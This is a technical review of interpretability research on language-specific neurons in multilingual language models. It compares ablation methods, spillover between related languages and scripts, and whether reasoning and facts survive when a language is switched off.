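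An experiment on switching languages fits this description. The researchers tried to make the model continue English text in another language by mean-patching its English neurons and activating those of the new language. This worked 75 percent of the time with the English neurons whose average activation is below zero, but only 1 percent of the time with LAPE's English neurons. Switching into English worked 97 percent of the time with LAPE's neurons and 71 percent with the negative ones. The researchers describe the negative neurons as a circuit for switching away from English.

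In the paper's control, shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations added 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons. This rules out the size of the shift as the cause. The control can't show whether the increase comes from removing a language signal or from adding a false one, because random neurons mostly carry no signal about language.

False signals may matter in other languages too. The Spanish neurons average about 1.2 on Spanish and almost exactly zero on other languages, so zeroing and mean-patching should have nearly the same effect, but mean-patching does eleven times as much damage. About 2 percent of these neurons, or roughly a dozen, average below zero on Spanish. If those dozen are active on other languages, mean-patching switches them on, which could explain most of the difference.

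This distinction matters when removing a language because an intervention that adds a false signal can stop a model from using English without removing its knowledge of English.

### Why the experiments disagree

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a component's output into its average over some reference text and the variation around that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean-patching replaces the output with the average and so removes only the variation. Zeroing a neuron therefore tests whether the model needs anything the neuron contributes to process French, and mean-patching tests whether the model needs the neuron to behave differently in French than in other languages.

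The value assigned to a switched-off neuron matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average values. The two methods gave almost identical patterns of damage (correlations of 0.99 or higher) in five models whose units average close to zero. In GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero, the correlation was 0.54.

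Mondal and colleagues also tried a third replacement value, each neuron's 10th-percentile activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the share of Vietnamese reading questions answered exactly from 41 percent to 10 percent, while zeroing cut it to 32 percent. For Hindi, zeroing had the larger effect, cutting the share from 38 percent to 23 percent, while the 10th-percentile value cut it to 37 percent. Using a lower value evidently does not always deactivate neurons more completely.

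The measured damage depends as much on the test as on the replacement value. Mean-patching the distribution-aware neurons in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity about 3.3-fold on average, but lowered accuracy on Belebele by only 4.9 points, or 22 percent of the model's margin over guessing. A model can assign much lower probability to the words in a text and still rank the right answer to a question first.

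This helps to explain CRANE's result for LAPE. In the same Belebele test, mean-patching LAPE's neurons lowered accuracy by 2.75 points, about an eighth of the margin above guessing. Over all seven languages, 392 answers changed from right to wrong and 219 from wrong to right, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. LLaMA-2 7B starts only 12 points above guessing in Vietnamese, so losing an eighth of its margin would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points. That is about the size of the sampling error on a 900-question exam, so such an effect could easily have gone undetected.

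The number of neurons matters too. Armstrong and colleagues repeat CRANE's objection that activity doesn't imply necessity, but their own share score also measures only activity. Zeroing the neurons it selects still does severe and selective damage. They zero several times as many neurons per language as LAPE selects. Choosing neurons by activity can therefore find ones the model needs, provided the score accounts for how strongly they activate and the set is large enough.

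### What remains in dispute

These differences in method don't explain everything. Tang and colleagues zeroed LAPE's neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and the ratings of its written answers fell by about 1 to 2 points in every language they tested. When Le and Li did the same in the 7B model with a similar set of questions, the Chinese and Vietnamese ratings rose by about 0.3. Those ratings had little room to fall because they were already close to the minimum. But the 7B chat model started at about 7 in both languages, and its Vietnamese rating rose by 0.3 while its Chinese rating fell by only 0.1.

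Some of the neurons, which came from the base model, may have changed their role during chat training. That can't fully explain the gap, because CRANE's Vietnamese neurons came from the same base model and still lowered the chat version's Vietnamese rating by 2.1 points. Perhaps LAPE works better in larger models, where Tang and colleagues found that neurons tend to specialise in a single language, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the gap.

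Changing only the score used to rank neurons can also change the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for language-selective neurons in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. It ranked neurons once by activation times gradient, which is close to relevance, and once by the difference in activation strength between languages. It located language-specific neurons, but the measured asymmetry between languages reversed direction when the ranking changed.

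It is also unclear whether relevance or the shape of the activations better identifies the neurons a model needs for a given language. CRANE's evidence is mostly exam scores after zeroing, the distribution-aware evidence is mostly next-token loss after mean-patching, and neither paper tests the neurons the other selected. For English, the zeroing results don't even settle whether the model has a small set of neurons that it needs for English but not for other languages.

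## What happens to the other languages?

A method that removes French is of limited use if it also removes Spanish. The off-diagonal cells of a damage matrix measure this spillover. In most published matrices they are close to zero when the test is next-token prediction, but one study of written answers found large spillover, especially between languages that share a script. Some of the matrices with the least spillover come from methods that don't switch off neurons shared between languages. This protects the other languages but can leave the target language largely intact.

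### Spillover in written answers

Tang and colleagues measured perplexity in LLaMA-2 7B and call the effect on other languages negligible. The main exception they note is that switching off the neurons for either Chinese or Japanese also damages the other. Their results were much less clear-cut when they tested written answers in LLaMA-2 70B. GPT-4 rated those answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows how many points each language's average rating fell. A negative number means the rating rose.

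| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
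| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French neurons did (2.50). The reverse effect was nearly as strong, as the Spanish rating fell from 3.51 to 2.29 without the French neurons and to 2.01 without the Spanish ones.

Chinese and Japanese share about 25 percent of their neurons. Switching off the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.09 points, slightly more than it lowered the Japanese score. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the Japanese score by 0.55 points, about half as much as switching off the Japanese neurons did.

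Spillover also reached unrelated languages. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores by about a point each, as much as it lowered the Vietnamese score. Across all the languages tested, switching off one language's neurons lowered its own score by 1.39 points on average and each other language's score by 0.63, nearly half as much. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on average, so the spillover is not just the result of losing a few thousand neurons.

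Small errors build up as a model writes, so a fault that barely changes perplexity can ruin a long answer. This is a likelier reason than model size that perplexity showed much less spillover. Tang and colleagues report that neurons in larger models are less often shared between languages, so the 70B model should have had less spillover, not more. LAPE can also assign one neuron to several languages, so switching off "the Spanish neurons" switches off some of the French ones too.

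### How the selection rule affects spillover

Zeng and colleagues published a full damage matrix for nine languages in BLOOM 7B. The table shows part of it, with damage measured as the percentage rise in perplexity on each language.

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English | French | Spanish | Portuguese | Hindi | Vietnamese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.9% | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
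| Spanish | 1.5% | 2 | 4 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese | 1.8% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% | 18 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 83 | 16 |
| Arabic | 9.4% | 55 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 109 | 64 | 309 |
| Random | 10% | 12 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons did little damage to the model's Spanish, and more than a third as much to its Portuguese, a very similar language. Loss rose by 0.16 nats on Spanish and 0.06 nats on Portuguese, which is a 6 percent increase in perplexity on Portuguese.

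The selection rule also keeps this number low. A neuron belongs to a language only if its score on that language is more than two standard deviations above its average across the nine languages. Suppose a neuron scores 1 on Spanish and Portuguese and 0 on the other seven. Its average is 0.22 and its standard deviation is 0.42, so its Spanish and Portuguese scores are each only 1.87 standard deviations above average, and the rule assigns it to neither language. With two more languages on which the neuron scored 0, those scores would be 2.12 standard deviations above average, and it would count as both Spanish and Portuguese.

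Switching off the Arabic neurons did far more harm to other languages. It raised perplexity on every one of them by 47 to 109 percent, while switching off a slightly larger random set raised it by only 10 to 13 percent. The number of neurons can't be the reason, because the Vietnamese set is almost as large and did little more harm to other languages than the random set.

The Arabic set may include neurons that the model needs for every language. A neuron that scores 12 on Arabic and 10 on each of the other eight languages is 2.83 standard deviations above its average on Arabic, the highest value possible with nine languages. It would count as an Arabic neuron under the rule, even though it matters almost as much for the others. Hindi, where performance fell most after Arabic, belongs to a different language family and uses a different script, so language relatedness is a poor explanation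 for the damage to other languages.

### The Chinese–Japanese cluster

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* treats shared neurons as a separate category and assigns each one to a group of two or three languages. The table shows how many neurons it found for each of seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Neurons of its own | Shared neurons | Percentage shared |
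|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93 |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 43 |
| English | 188 | 76 | 29 |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26 |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8 |

Chinese has almost no neurons of its own in this model, so patching them had little effect. The largest shared group is 232 neurons for Chinese and Japanese. Mean-patching that group added 1.24 nats on Chinese Wikipedia text and 0.92 on Japanese. The results on FLORES+ were similar, at 1.12 and 0.89.

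This method is therefore a poor way to remove Chinese from this model. Patching only the neurons specific to Chinese leaves the language intact, and patching the shared ones damages Japanese almost as much as Chinese.

Japanese is easier to target. Patching its own 247 neurons adds 1.60 nats. The writing systems may explain the difference. Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two syllabic scripts that Chinese doesn't use, so a neuron that responds only to those scripts will respond only to Japanese. Chinese text has fewer features that distinguish it from Japanese text.

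The same pattern appears in other models. In Aya 23 8B, a model built for multilingual use, Chinese and Japanese again share the largest group of neurons, 355 in total. Patching the neurons that belong to Chinese alone added 0.25 nats on Chinese. Also patching the shared neurons raised this to 2.36 nats, and most of the extra spillover was on Japanese. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar Chinese–Japanese group.

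Some groups of shared neurons reflect a model's training more than any similarity between the languages. In Qwen3 4B, English shares more neurons with Chinese alone than with any other language or pair of languages, which the researchers attribute to the model's heavy training on Chinese. In SmolLM3 3B, which officially supports neither Indonesian nor Vietnamese, patching a small group of neurons shared by those two unrelated languages considerably worsened the model's performance in both.

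French and Spanish look far more separable here than in the written answers from LLaMA-2 70B. They share a group of 129 neurons, about 13 percent of the French total and 15 percent of the Spanish, and patching this group does little damage. Patching each language's own neurons damages that language far more, and the spillover to other languages averages only 0.006 nats across all seven target languages. But the method puts neurons that respond similarly to French and Spanish in a separate group, so its "French" set leaves out the neurons most likely to affect Spanish. The test also measures next-token prediction, which may miss damage that shows up in written answers.

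*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports less damage to other languages from switching off shared neurons. It calls a neuron "language-related" if several languages use it but not all. Switching off a language's specific and related neurons together hurt that language more than switching off the specific ones alone, and had little effect on the others. The paper's explanation is that each language shares its related neurons with many others, so no other single language depends on most of them.

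That doesn't describe Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, where 58 percent of the neurons belong to the one group shared with Japanese, though it may be true of many other languages. The low spillover may also come from including many unimportant neurons. The distribution-aware study compared the two methods on four language groups in that model. The language-related method selected 1,329 neurons, while the study's own method selected 465 and did about seven times as much damage per neuron to the languages in each group.

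### Why the comparison languages matter

Armstrong and colleagues found strong Chinese neurons and almost no overlap between the neurons for different languages. Switching off the Chinese set in Mistral 7B raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese but only 0.013 on English. In each of their three models, switching off one language's neurons changed the loss on the other languages by an average of between −0.06 and 0.01 nats after subtracting the random control, so the effect was about the same as switching off random neurons.

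The small overlap is weak evidence that the languages are separate. The largest overlap, between Spanish and Chinese in Mistral, is 0.0029 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number in at least one of the two sets. With about 9,200 neurons per set, that is roughly 53 shared neurons, compared with about 180 for two random sets of that size.

The neuron sets overlap less than chance would predict because each neuron's activity shares must add up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues found similarly little overlap between most of their sets for academic subjects, even though switching off a set did not selectively harm the intended subject.

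Their damage matrix is much better evidence, but it covers only English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. The neuron in the earlier example has average activations of 0.2, 0.3, 2.4 and 0.1 on these, which gives it a Chinese share of 0.80. If the researchers had included Japanese, and the neuron also averaged 2.4 on Japanese text, its Chinese and Japanese shares would each be 0.44, below the 0.60 threshold for a strong preference.

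The experimenter can also see damage only in the languages tested. Switching off the Chinese neurons in Mistral may have severely damaged its Japanese, but the matrix has no Japanese column. Armstrong and colleagues expect weaker separation for languages whose training text shares many tokens with English.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to LAPE, which can only define a neuron as language-specific relative to the other languages in the experiment. A claim that a language is separable is therefore incomplete unless it names the languages used for comparison. The most demanding comparison would include the target's closest relatives and every major language that uses its script.

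### Family and script across 21 languages

The study by Gurgurov and colleagues covers 21 languages, including many such relatives. Besides the large overlap between Swedish and Danish, they found 250 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that belong to both Dutch and Afrikaans, more than half of either language's set. Romance languages also share many neurons. Languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese, Tibetan and Hindi, share few neurons with languages that use the Latin alphabet. The same patterns appear in the other models they tested.

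The overlap seems to affect what the models can do. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the activations of one Germanic or Romance language's neurons, translation and question answering tended to improve in other languages of the same family. They did not publish a matrix of how much each language's performance drops when another's neurons are switched off, so the study is better evidence that languages share neurons than that switching off one language harms others.

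Rahmanisa and colleagues found similar relationships in SeaLLMs 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages. The neurons for Indonesian and Malay, whose speakers can largely understand one another, overlap strongly. So do those for Chinese and Japanese, for the Romance languages, and for French and Haitian Creole. More surprisingly, Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili share neurons although they come from three continents. All three are scarce in training data, so some of these neurons may respond to unfamiliar text in general.

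The effects of language family and script are hard to separate in such results, because related languages usually share a script. The 21 languages include two exceptions. Polish and Russian are both Slavic, and Maltese and Arabic are both Semitic, but the languages in each pair use different scripts. If the low overlap between languages with Latin and non-Latin scripts extends to these pairs, script matters more than family. Gurgurov and colleagues do not discuss either pair separately.

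### Script, vocabulary or grammar

The ratings from LLaMA-2 70B offer a rough test of whether a shared script matters when languages are not closely related. French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet, but only French and Spanish are closely related. Excluding that pair, switching off the neurons for one of these languages lowered the rating of another by 0.77 points on average. The average drop was 0.42 between one of these languages and Chinese or Japanese, whichever language's neurons were switched off. Part of the gap comes from Japanese, which started with a low rating and had little room to fall. Without the ratings of Japanese answers, the second average rises to 0.52, still well below 0.77.

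*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tested the effect of script more directly, by changing the script and keeping the language. The researchers used a program to rewrite sentences from languages with non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, then ran LAPE on both versions in Llama 3.2 1B. The two resulting sets of neurons typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, though they should have been nearly the same if the neurons responded to the language itself. Even removing the accents from the Latin version of Hindi produced a largely different set.

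This separation may arise partly because the model had seen little romanised text and hardly understood it. Poor understanding is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the researchers found the same separation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which understand romanised text better.

They also found almost no overlap between romanised text and English, and concluded that romanised Hindi does not move towards English inside the model. This evidence is weaker, because LAPE usually finds very few English neurons. If English had 60 neurons and romanised Hindi had 600, the Jaccard overlap would be at most 0.1, even with every English neuron in the Hindi set.

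*The Latin Substrate* (2026) suggests how script could matter so much. When a model writes a word in an Indian script, pieces of the word often appear in Latin letters in the model's middle-to-upper layers before the final form does. If the model works out such words partly in Latin letters and then converts them, the conversion would need neurons that Latin-script languages don't need. This would fit the low overlap between the two kinds of language and the concentration of language-specific neurons in the late layers of recent models.

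Word order seems to matter less. The romanisation study also shuffled the words within each sentence, and most languages kept a large part of their neurons. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. But shuffling leaves word endings in place, and these carry much of the grammar in languages like Russian, so the experiment can't rule out neurons that respond to inflection.

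Shared vocabulary is the hardest of the three to isolate, because a model processes text as tokens, and two languages can share many tokens only if they share a script. Chinese and Japanese share both characters and many of the words written with them. French and Haitian Creole are a more informative pair, because Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French but has a very different grammar. However, both use the Latin alphabet, so the pair still doesn't separate shared vocabulary from shared script.

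### Dialects and other close pairs

Arabic dialects allow a test in which the script stays the same. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and to the dialects of six cities. They used two Arabic-focused models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B. The sentences came in translated pairs, so differences in topic should not affect the result.

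| Pairs compared | ALLaM 7B, average Jaccard overlap | Fanar 9B, average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two dialects | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A dialect and Modern Standard Arabic | 0.09 | 0.14 |

For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 means that 57 percent of each set is shared, while 0.09 means about 17 percent. The Aleppo and Beirut dialects overlap especially strongly, as do those of Doha and Riyadh. All seven varieties use Arabic letters, so script can't explain the gap between the dialects and the standard language. Differences in vocabulary and word forms are more likely causes.

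The neurons may not be very selective, though, because Elozeiri and colleagues kept those with the lowest 1 percent of LAPE scores, and some neurons will always meet that cutoff, however similar the varieties are. They also tried multiplying the chosen neurons' activations while the models generated text. Amplifying a dialect's neurons strengthened some dialects when the prompt was already in dialect, but could not make the models switch to a dialect when the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic. Suppressing the neurons of the standard language or of competing dialects did not consistently help.

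There appear to be no published measurements of how much switching off one dialect's neurons harms another dialect, or of the same effect between languages as close as Swedish and Danish or Indonesian and Malay. The large overlaps in neurons suggest that the harm would be severe.

Experiments on programming languages provide a partial substitute. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to English and 11 programming languages, many of which have similar keywords and syntax. With one choice of settings, switching off a language's neurons mainly raised perplexity on that language, but this result did not hold up when the researchers varied how many neurons they switched off. C# and Java, which closely resemble several of the others, were especially hard to isolate. In CodeLlama 7B, English was the only language for which switching off its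 neurons clearly did more damage to that language than to the rest.

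## Do reasoning and knowledge survive?

Switching off one language's neurons usually leaves a model able to reason in its other languages. The main exception is a group of attention neurons in the middle layers, which the model also needs for English. It is less clear whether the model keeps facts it learned in the removed language, because no published experiment appears to test this directly.

### A shared middle stage

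Tang and colleagues proposed that the early layers convert text in any language into a common representation. If a model also solves problems in that representation, it needs its French neurons only to convert French text into it and the answer back into French.

The best-known evidence for such a stage comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which used the logit lens to study three sizes of Llama-2. This technique converts the vector after each layer, not just the last, into next-token probabilities, which show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

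One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for "fleur". In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for flower nor the English one had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only towards the end, with most of its rise in the last five layers. The researchers saw the same sequence when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

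Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English. The logit lens can't fully separate the two explanations, because it has to output some word from the vocabulary. It would show "flower" for any vector that lay nearest to that word.

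Later work supports the idea but finds that the lean towards English varies. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to the model's running vector to push its text towards a topic. Vectors built from English text worked better than others, even when the model was writing in another language. Models that are more multilingual, such as Aya 23 35B, relied less on English, and Gemma 2 27B relied on it most. Zhao and colleagues found that the middle layers leaned towards Chinese in a version of Llama with extensive further training on Chinese. The shared stage seems to lean towards whichever language dominates the training.

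If this picture is right, switching off the French neurons that handle input and output should make an arithmetic problem harder for the model in French but not in English. Switching off neurons that do the shared work should worsen performance in every language.

### Arithmetic and commonsense questions

Zhao and colleagues tested both predictions in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B with the MGSM arithmetic problems. They switched off the neurons that PLND had assigned to German, French, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. The table shows accuracy in percent. The "other" columns average the five languages, each tested with its own neurons off, and the English columns show the average effect of the same interventions on English.

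| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other | Mistral, English | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Language's own, early and late layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| The same, plus middle feed-forward layers | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| Language's own, middle layers only | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Random, middle layers only | 18.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 24.0 |
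| Random, all layers | 19.6 | 12.5 | 45.2 | 26.8 |

The first prediction holds up well. Switching off neurons outside the middle layers lowered scores by 5 to 8 points in the target languages and by about 2 in English, which is within the sampling error of a 250-problem test. The researchers chose the boundaries between the blocks partly to minimise the loss in English on a reading test, which biases the result somewhat in the prediction's favour.

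Much of the arithmetic survived even in the target language. Mistral's accuracy fell only from 31.2 to 28.0 percent on Spanish problems, but it fell from 21.2 to 9.2 percent on German ones. The loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons worse, because a model that misreads a German problem will get it wrong however well it can calculate.

Switching off language neurons in the middle layers lowered Vicuna's English accuracy by 13.2 points, about two thirds of its score, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it by only 2.0. Switching off its "German" neurons did the most harm to English, cutting accuracy from 20.4 to 3.6 percent. In Mistral, English accuracy dropped by 7.8 points without the language neurons and by 6.8 without random neurons from the same layers. Almost any damage to Mistral's middle layers seems to hurt its arithmetic, so this result alone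 is poor evidence that its language neurons are also used for English.

A second test answers this question for Mistral. On commonsense questions, switching off the language neurons in the middle attention blocks lowered English scores by 24.1 points in Vicuna and 10.1 in Mistral. Scores in the other languages fell by 9.2 points in Vicuna and 8.6 in Mistral. Switching off random neurons throughout the middle layers lowered English scores by only 1.8 and 0.6 points respectively, so general fragility can't explain the larger drops.

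Calling these middle attention neurons "language-specific" seems inaccurate, because PLND does not exclude neurons that the model uses for all text, and these seem to be among them. Zhao and colleagues interpret the English losses as a sign that the models reason in English at this stage. That may be right, but it would mean that other languages also rely on these neurons, so an experimenter who wants to remove only German should leave them on.

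Switching off the middle feed-forward neurons, by contrast, lowered scores on the commonsense questions by at most 0.3 points in English and by 2.0 to 2.4 points in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that feed-forward layers hold knowledge tied to particular languages. The drop in the other languages is small for such a broad claim, but the results do suggest that switching off these neurons does little harm to English.

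### English word problems with other neurons off

Armstrong and colleagues tested side effects on reasoning more directly. They switched off 2 percent of each model's feed-forward neurons and gave the model 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
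| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Program code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |

With so few problems, chance alone produces large differences. If a model solves 34 percent of problems, the standard error of its score is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 150) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5.5 points if the runs are independent. These runs used the same problems, so the true figure is probably smaller, but calculating it would require the results for each problem. As a rough guide, a difference below about 10 points could easily be chance.

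Relative to the random control, switching off the Spanish neurons changed accuracy by −4.0, 0.0 and −3.3 points, and switching off the Chinese neurons changed it by −1.3 points in Qwen and +0.7 in Mistral. These changes are all well within the range expected by chance. The 10-point drop for Chinese in Llama is about two standard errors, but with six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one change would be this large even if the neurons had no effect.

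Armstrong and colleagues treat the Llama result as real and attribute it to the training data, but chance is a simpler explanation. They suppose that Llama was trained on more mathematics in Chinese than the other two models, so its Chinese neurons came to be used for some mathematics too. They have no figures on the training data, and the results for Qwen make their explanation unlikely. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on far more mathematics in Chinese than Llama, yet switching off its Chinese neurons hardly affected the score.

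Switching off the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than the random control did. That difference is between three and six standard errors, much too large to be chance. For these English problems, the code neurons mattered more than the English ones in all three models. One possible reason is that program code is full of numbers and operations, while the English text used to select neurons came from Wikipedia.

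Switching off neurons may harm a model's mathematics even when they are chosen at random, which would make it harder to remove a language without side effects. In the random control, accuracy fell by 8.0 points in Llama and 6.7 in Mistral, but rose by 5.3 in Qwen. None of these changes is clearly beyond chance, and Armstrong and colleagues drew only one random set per model. If the losses are real, though, switching off 2 percent of a model's neurons can be enough to remove a fifth of its mathematics score. Comparing results only with the random control hides this loss. Measured against the intact model, Llama lost about half of its score when its Chinese neurons were off.

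### Removing directions instead of neurons

Some researchers remove a direction in the model's running vector, and that direction may involve many neurons at once. Suppose the vector at some layer is (3, 4), and only the first coordinate differs between languages. Removing that direction completely leaves (0, 4), and removing half of it leaves (1.5, 4). In a real model the direction doesn't line up with a single coordinate, so the experimenter first has to estimate it.

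Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, who are a different group from the one behind PLND, averaged each model's vectors over many problems in each of 11 languages. They then found the directions along which these averages differ. If the columns of a matrix U are those directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

where λ sets how much of the language component to remove. They removed part of it in the middle layers and added some back in the upper layers, so that the model would still answer in the right language.

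Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models they tested, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Scores on a pronoun test and a general knowledge exam also rose. When they removed the directions in the upper layers instead, the models often stopped answering in the language of the question, and stronger removal made them default to English. The researchers conclude that a model's language signals interfere with its reasoning, and that the two can be separated.

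Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked this conclusion and found several problems. The first is that the code released with the earlier paper picks the best λ separately for each language, apparently by its score on the test itself, though the published results may not have come from this version of the code. Choosing λ this way can show a gain even when no setting helps. If five settings each changed 25 of a language's 250 answers at random, and each change was equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, the best of the five would still improve the score by about 2.3 percentage points on average.

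A second problem is that a model can score higher by switching to an easier language. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5 7B, using the same settings for every language. They counted how often an answer was both correct and in the problem's language. The table shows the unedited model, the version with the highest accuracy, and the version with the most answers that met both conditions.

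| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half the standard dose | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, standard dose | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

Twelve of the 37 versions raised accuracy, but only three raised the combined score. The best gain, 1.6 points, still needs confirmation because the researchers chose that version using the same problems they used to measure the gain.

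They also produced the accuracy gains without changing the model's activations, by leaving each problem in its original language but replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English or Chinese ones. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with English examples and 3.4 with Chinese ones, but the model mostly stopped answering in the original language. The gain doesn't require that switch. When they gave GLM-Z1 9B English examples and told it to answer in the language of the problem, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 74.6 percent, and 97 percent of the answers were in the right language. This is consistent with a shared stage that works best in an English context and whose results the model can still express in another language.

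The directions contain only part of the language signal. Punglia and colleagues completely removed ten directions at one layer at a time and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier still identified which of the 11 languages the text was in more than 99.7 percent of the time. A classifier trained before the removal scored only 24 to 36 percent in three of the four models, so the removal had changed the signal without eliminating it. The gains in arithmetic therefore show that a model can do without these particular directions in its middle layers, but not that reasoning survives the removal of a language.

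Experiments on sparse-autoencoder features, the kind that Neural FOXP2 acts on, give mixed results. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed two features for each language and found that prediction worsened much more in that language than in others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) suppressed such features in Llama 3.2 1B. This changed perplexity but had no reliable effect on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. But suppressing the features in every layer could disrupt several languages at once.

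Other features link language and reasoning more closely. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) looked for features that could carry reasoning ability from English to Thai, Korean or Vietnamese. Activating them improved reasoning in those languages, and suppressing them harmed reasoning in English more than suppressing similar random features did. This shows that a difference between a model's English and Thai activations can include part of its reasoning, so a method that removes everything distinctive about English might remove that part too. The result may not apply to typical English features, because the researchers chose these ones for helping with reasoning.

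### Facts learned in the removed language

Some facts may appear in a model's training data only in Turkish. To find out whether such facts survive the removal of Turkish, an experimenter could train a model on invented facts written in Turkish, switch off its Turkish neurons, and test it on those facts in English. The closest evidence comes from unlearning studies, which remove a fact but keep the language.

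Even an intact model often can't use a fact outside the language it learned it in. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on facts about fictional authors in one language and then asked about them in five. The scores below, out of 100, measure how often an answer meant the same as the correct one. The last column shows how much the score for English questions rose when the researchers told the model to answer in the language it had learned the facts in.

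| Language of the facts | Asked in that language | Asked and answered in English | Gain from answering in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | +11 |
| German | 90 | 16 | +33 |
| Russian | 95 | 12 | +20 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | +33 |

The gains suggest that an English question often reaches the Turkish fact inside the model, but that the model then fails to express it in English. A model that can no longer write Turkish loses the better of the two routes and is left with the one that scored 11. Facts that exist only in the removed language could therefore become almost unreachable, even though the model still stores them.

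The problem is probably much smaller for ordinary knowledge. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears many times and in many languages in a model's training data, while Xiang and colleagues taught their facts in a single language with brief extra training. Removing Turkish should mainly threaten knowledge that is rare outside Turkish text, such as details of local history.

When a model has learned a fact in several languages, blocking it in one usually leaves it available in the rest. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught Aya Expanse 8B facts about fictional authors in ten languages and then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. The model became much less likely to give the correct answers in that language, and with three methods the effect was mostly limited to that language. Some of it spread between pairs of closely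 related or widely used languages, such as English and French.

This shows that a model's access to a fact can depend on the language of the question. It doesn't show that facts move freely between languages, because the model was trained on each fact in all ten languages and may have kept ten partly separate versions, then lost one.

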